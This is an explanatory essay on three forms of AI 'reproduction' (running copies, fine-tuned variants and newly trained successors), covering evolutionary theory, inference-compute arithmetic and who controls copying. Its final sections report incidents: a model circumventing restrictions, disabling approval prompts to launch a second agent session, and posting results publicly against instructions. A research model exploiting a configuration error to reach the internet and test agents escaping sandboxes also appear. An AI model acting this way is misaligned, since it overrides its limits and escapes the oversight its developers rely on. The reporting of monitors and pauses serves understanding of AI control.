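# Three forms of AI reproduction: running copies, fine-tuned variants and newly trained successors

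## What counts as reproduction for an AI system?

An AI system can multiply in three ways: its operator can run more copies of the same model, someone can alter an existing model to make a variant, or a developer can train a new model from scratch with code, data or text that earlier models helped to produce. Writers who apply evolutionary theory to AI tend to treat all three as reproduction, and their disagreement over whether AI could evolve beyond human control is largely about who controls that reproduction. Biologists have argued for about two centuries over what counts as reproduction in plants, colonies and viruses, and a fair amount of what they worked out also applies to software.

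### Models, tokens and computation

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is a very long list of numbers plus a fairly short program for combining them with an input. The numbers are called parameters or weights, which mean nearly the same thing, though "the weights" can also mean the file that holds the numbers. The program handles text in tokens, which are chunks of a few letters, often a whole short word. Given a series of tokens, it uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, through multiplication and addition. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and ordinary inference does not change the weights.

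Training changes a model's weights. In pre-training, the weights start as random numbers. The training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning continues this process from the weights of a trained model, usually on far less material, such as sample conversations, legal documents, or tasks with a score for each answer.

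The unit for all this computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single addition or multiplication. It counts an amount of work. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar in print, is a speed.) Two rules of thumb convert the size of a model into FLOP:

- training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens;
- inference takes about 2 × parameters for each token.

The 2 is there because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training uses the same 2 operations to make the prediction and about 4 more to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Both rules leave out some computation, most obviously the extra work that long texts require, and assume a dense model, in which every weight is used for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and for those the formula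 counts only the active weights.

Every compute calculation from here on uses the same hypothetical model, called the example model. It is a dense model with 30 billion parameters that its developer pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³), or about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so it would have to process 108 trillion tokens, three times the amount in its training text, before running it had used as much compute as pre-training.

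### The three forms in one family

Suppose the developer puts the example model behind a chat service. The developer loads the weights into the memory of some chips, creating a loaded copy that can serve many users at once. Each conversation is a running copy, or instance. So is each agent process, in which the model uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task over many steps. A popular service may have many thousands of running copies at once but far fewer loaded copies.

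If a law firm obtains a model's weights, fine-tunes them on contracts and saves the result as a new file, that file is a variant. People also make variants by merging, which combines the weights of several models into one set, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Either method leaves the original files unchanged. By this definition, the developer's chat model is itself a variant of the pre-trained model it started from.

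To build a better model, a developer may pre-train a new one from fresh random weights on a larger body of text. This new model is a successor. The old model may have written some of the text and helped write the training software, and the successor may closely resemble it in manner and ability, but the successor inherits none of its weights. Product names don't reliably distinguish successors from variants, since a company can give either one a new version number.

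### What natural selection requires

Biologists usually define natural selection by way of reproduction, which is why it matters what deserves the name. The standard recipe comes from a geneticist. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, the third of which was that fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants) must itself be heritable. That was slightly wrong, or at least too strict. A philosopher of biology, Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points to a population in which height runs in families and fitness does not: height can still evolve from one generation to the next, even if the second generation has no fitness differences at all. Lewontin's own later wording, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, avoids the trouble. In outline:

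1. **Variation.** Members of the population differ in their traits.
2. **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. **Differential fitness.** Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection don't require genes, since offspring can resemble their parents through culture as well as through chromosomes. Nor do they require organisms to compete for resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Conditions this general might apply to software too, but they still include reproduction. Lewontin wrote that the things that may evolve are those with "variation, reproduction, and heritability".

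### Aspens, dandelions and viruses

To count offspring, a biologist has to distinguish a new individual from further growth of an old one. The standard example is the quaking aspen, in which hundreds or thousands of apparently separate trees, spread over many acres, can all be shoots from a single root system. Botanists call each apparent tree a ramet and the whole clone a genet. Godfrey-Smith (2018) uses the case in *Individuals* to ask whether an aspen that sends up another trunk has reproduced or only grown.

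Some biologists count producing a clone as growth rather than reproduction, because they treat organisms with the same genes as one individual, even when they are physically separate. Dandelions, for example, make seeds without sex, so the seedlings are clones of the mother plant. The ecologist Daniel Janzen concluded in 1977 that all the dandelions from one such line are parts of a single scattered individual, "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

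Godfrey-Smith rejects that as a general rule, and his main reason is hard to get around. Bacteria divide into near-identical cells. If new genes were necessary for a new individual, most bacterial division would be growth, and a strain that spread through a dish because it could tolerate a toxin would not be undergoing natural selection, which it plainly is. He adds that talk of genetic identity is an idealization anyway. In Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, there is a rough calculation for human cells: about 1.8 point mutations per division, so that two cells whose common ancestor lies 40 divisions back should differ at some 144 places. (Here AI is the purer case. A sound copy of a file of weights matches the original in every bit.)

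On his own account, reproduction is the production of a new individual, caused mainly by one or more specific earlier individuals of broadly the same kind. It therefore differs from growth, from the appearance of something with no definite parents, and from the making of artifacts and waste. Exact duplicates can count as separate individuals. He does not insist on settling borderline cases. If a strawberry plant sends out runners, and the new plants vary, differ in how many runners they make and pass on their traits, then the ingredients of Darwinian change are present, whatever we call the process.

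Reproducers also differ in where their copying machinery sits. A cell contains the equipment for its own division, while a virus relies on the cell it enters to copy its genes and build its protein coats. Godfrey-Smith calls viruses and genes scaffolded reproducers, because they multiply only with a great deal of outside machinery. Weights belong in this group. A file of weights lies inert on a disk until an operating system copies it, on a command from a person or another program. Even if that program is an AI agent, the copying machinery is still outside the file.

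On the philosopher James Griesemer's account, a copied file would not count as offspring, because a parent must contribute some of its own matter and no matter passes from one file to another. Godfrey-Smith offers retroviruses such as HIV as a counterexample. The infected cell makes every part of the new virus particle, so the parent virus supplies only the pattern, yet retroviruses evolve. This seems decisive against Griesemer's requirement, at least as a condition for undergoing selection.

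Outside machinery can impose reproduction on things that cannot reproduce by themselves. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports an experiment on mixtures of red and green fluorescent bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters picked the 30 wells closest to an even mix, which glows yellow, and started two new wells from each with samples of about a hundred cells. In a comparison line, they picked the wells at random. After 35 rounds, the faster-growing green cells had completely taken over the random line, while selection had maintained yellow mixtures in the other. The mixtures had parents and offspring only because the experimenters moved samples between plates. Rainey thinks AI devices would need even less help, because their reproduction requires only the transfer of algorithms from one device to another. This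 account fits the copying of a finished model well enough, but not the training of a new one.

### Which of the three is growth?

A thousand running copies of the example model look a lot like an aspen grove. They have one set of weights between them, as the trunks have one root system. Sameness alone can't settle the matter, given what the bacteria show. What tells more strongly for growth is that there is no descent among the running copies. Each one starts from the stored weights, and none starts from another running copy. They do vary, because each has a different conversation in front of it, but a quirk that develops in one conversation normally ends there. The strawberry's runners could pass their quirks on. (An operator can save a running copy's notes and feed them to a later one, which opens a channel of inheritance outside the weights.)

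To separate reproduction from growth, biologists often look for a bottleneck, a point at which the life cycle narrows to a single cell and development begins again. Each running copy does begin again, so by that test it looks more like a new individual than an aspen shoot does. But Godfrey-Smith offers the test for things made of many reproducing parts, such as animals and colonies, and says it does not seem to help with scaffolded reproducers, so the result should carry little weight here.

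The cells of a human body may be a better comparison than the aspen. They divide and differ slightly, but they all come from one fertilized egg, and a cell's success against its neighbours has little lasting effect unless it belongs to the line that produces eggs and sperm. Godfrey-Smith calls such cells partly "de-Darwinized". Running copies of one model are even less Darwinian, because they have identical weights and no offspring of their own. Selection can still act between models. When users switch from one model to another, the first loses running copies and the second gains them, so the number of copies measures how well each set of weights is doing, much as acreage does for an aspen clone.

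Copying a model file to someone else's disk differs from starting another conversation with the model, because the new holder can run the file, alter it or copy it again without going back to the source. The copy is identical to the original at first, but it no longer depends on it. Strawberry plants reproduce in a similar way, with a parent and its offshoot becoming independent once the runner between them breaks.

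Once the new holder alters the copy, there is little doubt that this counts as reproduction. A fine-tuned variant is a new file of the same kind as its parent, which can be identified. It differs from that parent, and anyone who fine-tunes it further will start with those differences. This meets every part of Godfrey-Smith's account, with the copying scaffolded from outside. Merging models is an even clearer case because, as he argues about sex, the offspring cannot simply be the continuation of two parents at once. The one exception is when a developer overwrites the old weights with the new ones. One model has then turned into another, as a caterpillar turns into a moth, and the number of models has not increased.

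Successors are the awkward case because their parentage is unclear. A successor is certainly something new, and it is of the same kind as the older models. But its weights come from a training run that people designed, on text from millions of writers. Several earlier models may have contributed too, and none of them need be the main cause. Godfrey-Smith contrasts reproduction with the appearance of a new individual without definite parents and with the making of an artifact, and training a successor is close to both.

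The case for parentage is stronger if the developer uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, because the new model then has an identifiable teacher. But the teacher may pass on only some of its traits. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, cause other proteins of the same type to take on their fold, and pass on only that feature. Godfrey-Smith thinks it very dubious that this is reproduction. A successor that picks up its predecessor's tone from a few million sample answers is a similar case, though one that learns nearly everything from a single teacher is much closer to being its offspring.

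### Retention without copying

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes an influential argument that natural selection will shape AI and will tend to favour selfish systems. Its account of selection makes the distinctions between copies, variants and successors look unnecessary. Hendrycks bases the claim that selection will shape AI on Lewontin's conditions, but he states the second condition as "retention", meaning that later iterations tend to resemble earlier ones. He says explicitly that retention does not require reproduction. Each generation of AI systems only has to copy earlier ones, learn from them or be influenced by them in some way. Training from scratch also qualifies, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He compares this to the history of ideas, in which alchemy developed into chemistry through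 teaching and imitation, without any equivalent of a chromosome.

He finds formal support in the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes between an earlier collection of individuals and a later one:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Z is the value of the trait, such as size. W is the number of descendants an individual has, divided by the average number. The first term on the right measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second is the average difference in the trait between descendants and their ancestors, weighted by how many descendants each ancestor has. *Evolution and Natural Selection* illustrates this with two large creatures (Z = 2) and two small ones (Z = 1). If the large pair leave two large offspring and one small one, and the small pair leave one small one, the first term is +0.25 because the large creatures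 left more offspring. The second is −0.25 because a large parent had a small child. The two terms cancel, and the average stays at 1.5.

Hendrycks is right that the equation does not assume copying. He says it requires similarity between iterations, but strictly it does not require even that, because any lack of resemblance shows up in the second term. It does need links from ancestors to descendants, because W has no value without them. The file history provides these links for variants, but the analyst has to supply them for a successor. If the training text includes output from a dozen older models, the analyst could count each of them as having left one descendant, a twelfth of one, or none. The equation balances under any of these answers, so it can't be a reason for choosing between them.

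Selection of some sort still quite plausibly acts on successors, as it acts on ideas and aircraft designs. But Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply to Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum, which all sorts of marginal cases satisfy. Empires compete and grow without any clear event of reproduction, and most computer viruses reproduce without mutating. We therefore learn rather little about how AI development will go from the fact that it meets the same conditions.

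The term "retention" covers a fresh conversation, a fine-tuned file and a new pre-training run, which makes it easy to attribute the properties of one to another. Hendrycks suggests that several generations of AI could pass in minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime. Starting another running copy may well be that quick, but it doesn't change the weights, so selection has no changes in them to accumulate. Newly trained successors can differ from earlier models as much as their developers like, but each one needs a training run. A million successive generations of the example model, each pre-trained from scratch, would take about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The argument from speed is strongest for fine-tuned variants, because their changes can be inherited and they take comparatively little compute to make.

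Human control also differs between these forms of reproduction. A person who can refuse the chips for a new pre-training run may have no control over a model file already on a stranger's disk. Writers disagree over whether human control of reproduction makes AI evolution a kind of breeding. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, regards AI systems as domesticated because people still decide which ones to develop and release, whereas Hendrycks expects competition to push people to give up those decisions. Boudry's example, that GPT-4 does not spawn GPT-5 on its own, concerns newly trained successors.

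## What does it take to run another copy of a model?

Running another copy of a model requires no training, because the weights already exist. The operator needs the weights file, chips with enough memory to hold it, and electricity. The number of copies a given set of chips can run depends on how fast each copy generates text, how much text it has to keep in context, and what counts as a copy.

### From a stored file to a conversation

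The example model's weights take up 60 GB at two bytes per parameter, a common precision. Rounding every weight to four bits, or half a byte, shrinks the file to 15 GB, usually with a small loss of quality.

The serving software starts the launch by reading this file from storage into the memory of one or more AI chips. Reading the larger file takes 12 seconds from a drive that delivers 5 GB a second. The chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted beside the processor, because ordinary memory is too slow. The loaded weights, called the loaded copy, stay in this memory unchanged for as long as the service runs.

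When a user sends a message, the model first processes all the message's tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. At each layer, every token gets a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses to draw on relevant earlier text when it processes later tokens. The software stores these lists in a key-value cache so the chips don't have to recalculate them for each new token. The second stage, decoding, produces the reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. At each step, the chips read the weights and the cache from memory, do the arithmetic and add the new token's key and value to the cache. Decoding stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

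The cache is the only large thing in chip memory that belongs to one conversation. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model on a chip with 40 GB of memory. The weights took up about 65% of the memory and the caches close to 30%. Each token needed 800 KB of cache, so a conversation of 2,048 tokens, the model's maximum, needed 1.6 GB. Physically, then, a running copy is little more than a cache and a place in the processing queue. If the cache is deleted, the software can rebuild it by running the saved text through prefill again.

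Reading 60 GB of weights to produce a single token is wasteful, so the software batches conversations and uses each reading for all of them. Early systems started a batch together and waited for the longest reply to finish before starting the next batch. With continuous batching, which *Nightjar* (2025) traces to a serving system called Orca, the software can remove finished conversations and add new ones after every token. A new running copy can therefore start as soon as the current step ends, if there is enough memory for its cache.

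Older software often left no room in memory for more conversations because it reserved enough for the longest possible conversation. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the memory reserved for caches held actual tokens. They adopted a method from operating systems, allocating memory in small blocks as needed, and the same chips then produced two to four times as much text without slowing responses for individual users.

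### Loaded copies and running copies

"The number of copies" can mean loaded copies of the weights or running copies of the model. The operator has to load the weights onto another set of chips only when the first set is full or too slow.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for a dense model on a single chip, with conversations short enough that their caches hardly matter:

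time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the speed at which the chip reads its memory, C its arithmetic speed and b the number of conversations in the batch. The first term, N × p / B, is the time to read the weights, and the second, 2 × N × b / C, is the time to do the arithmetic. While the first is larger, an extra conversation adds almost no time, because the processor would otherwise be idle while the weights are read. Once the second is larger, every extra conversation slows down all the others. The best batch size is the one that makes the two terms equal, b = p × C / (2 × B).

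We can use the speeds of Nvidia's GB200 chip, which is sold in racks of 72. According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, each rack has 13.4 TB of memory, reads 576 TB per second and does 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in four-bit arithmetic. Each chip therefore has about 186 GB of memory, reads 8 TB per second and does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A chip would take 1.9 milliseconds to read the four-bit version of the example model, and the best batch is about 310 conversations. In theory, the chip can produce the next token for all 310 in the time it needs for one.

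Caches quickly limit this. Suppose each conversation holds 8,000 tokens and the example model's cache is as compact as that of Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model that compresses its keys and values. Each conversation then needs about 280 MB of cache, by Epoch AI's figures. At 50 tokens a second, the chip has 20 milliseconds per token, enough to read 160 GB. The weights take up 15 GB of that, which leaves 145 GB for caches, or about 520 conversations. With the larger cache of the 2023 example, 800 KB per token, the same chip could serve only 22.

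Real hardware performs worse than its specifications. When Epoch AI fitted its theoretical model to 111 test runs, the runs achieved about 30% of the stated memory speed and lost a further 5 milliseconds at each step. Those figures would cut the 520 running copies to about 75. That estimate is probably too low for a model that fits on one chip, because the 30% also reflects time chips spend communicating with each other. Either way, one loaded copy can serve dozens or hundreds of running copies.

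The number of running copies also depends on how fast each one runs. For Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack, the total output in Epoch AI's theoretical model stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000-token inputs, and at about 130 users with 25,000-token inputs. The operator can add more users, but they all share the same output, so each gets fewer tokens per second. A company could truthfully report twice as many running copies by halving their speed, so every count below for the example model assumes 50 tokens a second.

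### How many copies a training budget would pay for

At that speed, a copy running continuously generates 4.32 million tokens a day. At 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, this takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a day, or 9.5 × 10¹⁹ a year. The pre-training compute of 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be enough to run about 68,000 copies continuously for a year, or 25 million for a day.

There is a general rule behind this. If we set the cost of training on D tokens, 6 × N × D, equal to the cost of generating T tokens, 2 × N × T, the number of parameters cancels:

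T = 3 × D

The compute used to train a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would take ten times as much compute to train and ten times as much to run, so its training compute would still be enough for 68,000 copy-years. If the developer increases both the parameters and the training text tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much compute, which is enough to run the larger model for ten times as many copy-years. The rule also holds for models that use only some of their weights on each token, because the compute for both training and running is proportional to the number of active weights.

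The amount of computation used in training depends on both the number of chips and how long they run. If pre-training took 90 days, the same chips could run about 280,000 copies at once, assuming they were equally efficient at training and running the model. A developer that rented the chips for training would have to pay for them again to run the copies.

The figure of 68,000 copy-years is an upper limit based on counting operations, and a real service would fall well short of it. The calculation covers only the tokens that a running copy writes, and an assistant usually reads far more than it writes. Epoch AI's standard request has 8,000 tokens of input for 1,000 of output. If the model processed all of that input afresh, each generated token would require nine times as much arithmetic, and the budget would cover about 7,600 copy-years. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is more typical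 of coding agents, it would cover about 2,600. Operators avoid some of this extra processing by keeping caches between requests, because an agent's next request largely repeats its last one. Long contexts also add arithmetic that the rule of 2 × N leaves out, because the model has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

Generation also uses less of a chip's arithmetic speed than training does. Each time a chip reads a weight in training, it applies it to thousands of tokens in parallel, but in generation it applies it to only one token per conversation. The chip with 520 conversations would be using only about 16% of its arithmetic speed. If training ran at 40% of peak speed and generation at 15%, the chip time used for pre-training would be enough for about 26,000 copy-years.

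Some of this loss, and perhaps all of it, can be recovered. Chips do four-bit arithmetic faster than the more precise arithmetic developers generally use for training. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The ceiling of 68,000 is therefore firm if compute is measured in operations, but less firm if it is measured in chip-hours.

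A copy-year is also not equivalent to a year of a person's work. Reasoning models generate a lot of working before they answer, and each token of that working costs the same as a token of the answer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) draws on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. If the example model needed as many, a copy running continuously would complete between half a working day and five working days of such tasks every 24 hours.

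### Karnofsky's several hundred million

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a much larger figure in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems with only human-level abilities could be dangerous because there could be so many of them. The computing power used to train the first human-level system, he wrote, could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That number of copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

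For this estimate, Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running it would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time for one copy. He adapted both figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with brains and evolution. His running figure was a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure was about ten times the computation the report expected to be available in 2036.

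The ratio of training compute to running compute is about 4,600 times higher in this estimate than for the example model. By the rule of three, the difference comes from the amount of training data. At 50 tokens a second, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second corresponds to a model with a trillion parameters. Training such a model using 10³⁰ FLOP would take about 170 quadrillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the example model. The public web has far less text than that, so most of the training would have to use something else, such as model-generated material or practice on tasks.

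Karnofsky's ratio is therefore a poor guide to models trained with today's methods. His broader point depends less on the ratio, because he treated one training budget as only a starting point. He expected the copies to earn money that their owners would spend on more hardware.

Several later writers also give estimates in the millions. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such estimates, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as expecting 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 and ten times as many of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who suggested perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after human-level AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His estimate assumes clusters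 of the size projected for about 2027.

These forecasts differ in what they count as a copy. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at the end of 2027 on 6% of its computing power. Each copy would produce 500 words a second, as much text as about 13 copies running at 50 tokens a second.

### How many run now

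By Anthropic's own count, its main internal platform had roughly 30,000 agents running at any given moment in August 2026, all of them on research and engineering tasks, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of these decisions came from that platform, each agent made one roughly every 80 seconds. An agent can spend part of that time waiting for a program to finish, so the 30,000 agents may well not all have been generating text continuously.

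Such a population doesn't need many chips. If the agents ran on a model like Kimi K2.6 and each generated 50 tokens a second, they would occupy about four 72-chip racks with 8,000-token inputs, or about 150 racks with 128,000-token inputs. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks by the end of 2025. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, and models larger than Kimi K2.6 would need more racks.

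Services for the public are much bigger. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's capacity for running models was equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. At 5% to 30% utilization, these could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, more than the example model's entire pre-training required. Epoch AI combined this with figures on ChatGPT messages to reach a median estimate of 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. At 50 tokens a second, that is the output of about 4.4 million running copies.

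The same analysis converts tokens into "digital workers", the number of people who would do the same amount of work on tasks the model can do. If a model's token is worth as much as a token of human thought, and people think at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, the answer is about 80 million. Using the METR tasks instead gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, which seems suitably wide for such a loose conversion. Dividing the available computation by the supposed computing speed of a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000.

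Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column shows that output divided by 50 tokens a second.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Running copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 400 million |
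| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 million |

With the same chips and model, longer inputs cut the number of running copies by a factor of 40. Nobody uses all these chips for this purpose, and a smaller model would allow more copies.

The October 2025 analysis assumed that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to serve its products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split between inference and research (including training) at roughly even, with research taking the larger share in 2024. These categories overlap, because much research now consists of running models. Anthropic's 30,000 agents, for example, were doing research and engineering. Copies also run outside the leading laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, these laboratories use a minority of the world's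 AI computing power, and the rest probably includes a good deal of inference with open-weight models.

### Memory chips and power

Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, so hardware limits the number of running copies, particularly high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM holds both the weights and the caches, and its speed usually limits decoding speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies HBM as the main bottleneck in AI chip production from 2025, after an earlier shortage of capacity for joining memory and processors in one package. The three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and the analysis forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Newer chips increase the competition for memory because each uses more of it. Nvidia's B300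 carries 288 GB, compared with 141 GB in the older H200.

Electricity is the other large requirement. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.9 gigawatts powered the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 4.4 million running copies derived above would each need a little over 100 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb, and together they would need the output of a fair-sized power station.

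Epoch AI expects the number of tokens that the world's chips can generate, for a model of fixed size, to grow about 3.4-fold a year, but demand seems to be growing faster. The number of tokens that Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, and so has one estimate for all providers together. The comparison is rough, because those totals mix large and small models in proportions unknown outside the companies. More efficient models could also absorb part of the demand. But Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. When the chips are at capacity, a new running copy for one customer has to wait for another customer's copy to finish, or slow it down.

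## Who decides how many copies run?

For a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, people approve budgets, quotas and ceilings rather than individual copies, and software starts and ends copies within those limits. For a model with open weights, which anyone may download, whoever has the hardware decides how many copies to run.

### Budgets and quotas

The developer first decides who may use the model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work, but neither decision set a number of copies.

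Usage limits also limit how many copies run, though only indirectly. Subscribers get an allowance, and businesses that connect their own software to a model usually get a rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens their account may use per minute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the model came back in July after a suspension, the company planned to let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and to charge usage credits after that. A developer can also turn new customers away. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 tier, in September 2026, when demand for its new GPT-6 Astra model strained its capacity, as reported by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

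A rate limit only loosely constrains the number of copies running, which equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose a customer of the example model may send 600 requests a minute, or ten a second, and the average reply is 2,000 tokens long. At 50 tokens a second, each reply takes 40 seconds, so 400 copies run at once. If the customer asks for more careful reasoning and the replies grow to 6,000 tokens, the same limit allows 1,200 copies.

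The operator also needs enough loaded copies of the weights, and software usually handles that too. Engineers set a rule for adding chips when demand rises and releasing them when it falls, with a minimum and a maximum. If each loaded copy serves 100 conversations comfortably, 400 conversations need four copies. When traffic doubles in the morning, the software loads four more without anyone's approval. If the engineers set the maximum at ten, probably some months earlier, requests beyond the first thousand or so have to wait, or fail.

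An agent can also increase the number of running copies by dividing a task among sub-agents, each of which is another copy. According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents are supposed to stay isolated in most of the company's training and evaluation settings, but some settings let them delegate work to each other. The person who assigns the task typically approves a budget. At 50 tokens a second, a single copy would take about 56 hours to use 10 million tokens, while a hundred copies would take about 33 minutes. Both would cost about the same, and the person paying may never find out how many copies ran.

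An extra copy can attract little attention. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that launched a second session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reach a tool it needed. The model used a setting that switches off the usual requests for approval. OpenAI lists the incident among several low-severity lapses, and objects to the unnecessary use of that setting but not to the second session.

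People still control the total number of copies, since they set each budget and limit and can lower it. But ordinary AI services start almost all copies without a human approving each one, so a rule requiring that approval would not describe how they work.

### Open weights

The developer of an open model decides whether to release it, but can't undo the release or control how many copies run afterwards. Someone who downloads the example model can run one copy on a good desktop machine or ten thousand in a data centre, and the developer can't close their account or lower their rate limit. A licence may set conditions, but it doesn't stop the file from loading. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was delaying its open model partly because the weights can't be taken back once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report of his post.

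Many users of open models pay a hosting company to run the model instead of downloading it themselves. The host sets quotas and rate limits, as the developer does for a closed model, but a customer whom one host refuses can get the same model from another.

### Switching a closed model off

The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can stop its copies. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everybody and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported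 the shutdown shortly after midnight and attributed it to the Commerce Department's export controls.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

A developer can cut off a very widely used model within hours, without finding the copies one by one, because they all depend on weights it controls. The method was crude, since an order about foreigners also cut off Americans, but the government had to write to only one company. If the weights had been open, Anthropic could have closed its own service but could not have stopped anyone else's copies.

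OpenAI's July 20 disclosure concerns a model that only some of its staff could use. The company had designed the model to work unattended for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying to get around it, where earlier models had stopped. After several incidents, OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that tracks a whole session rather than judging each action separately. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure.

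The new monitor can pause a single session and alert the user, who decides whether it can continue. This is one of the few decisions in the process that a person makes about a particular copy, and it comes after the copy has started.

Pausing the model could not undo what its copies had already done. Before the pause, one copy had posted a result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several people and a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7, had already used the method in their own work.

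A broader pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score) and "internal inference of our frontier models" on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

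OpenAI still ran some agents while training was paused. To test its repairs, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The company says it fixed these flaws before training resumed, and that the agents found no easy route to the internet that would have hidden their activity from its monitors.

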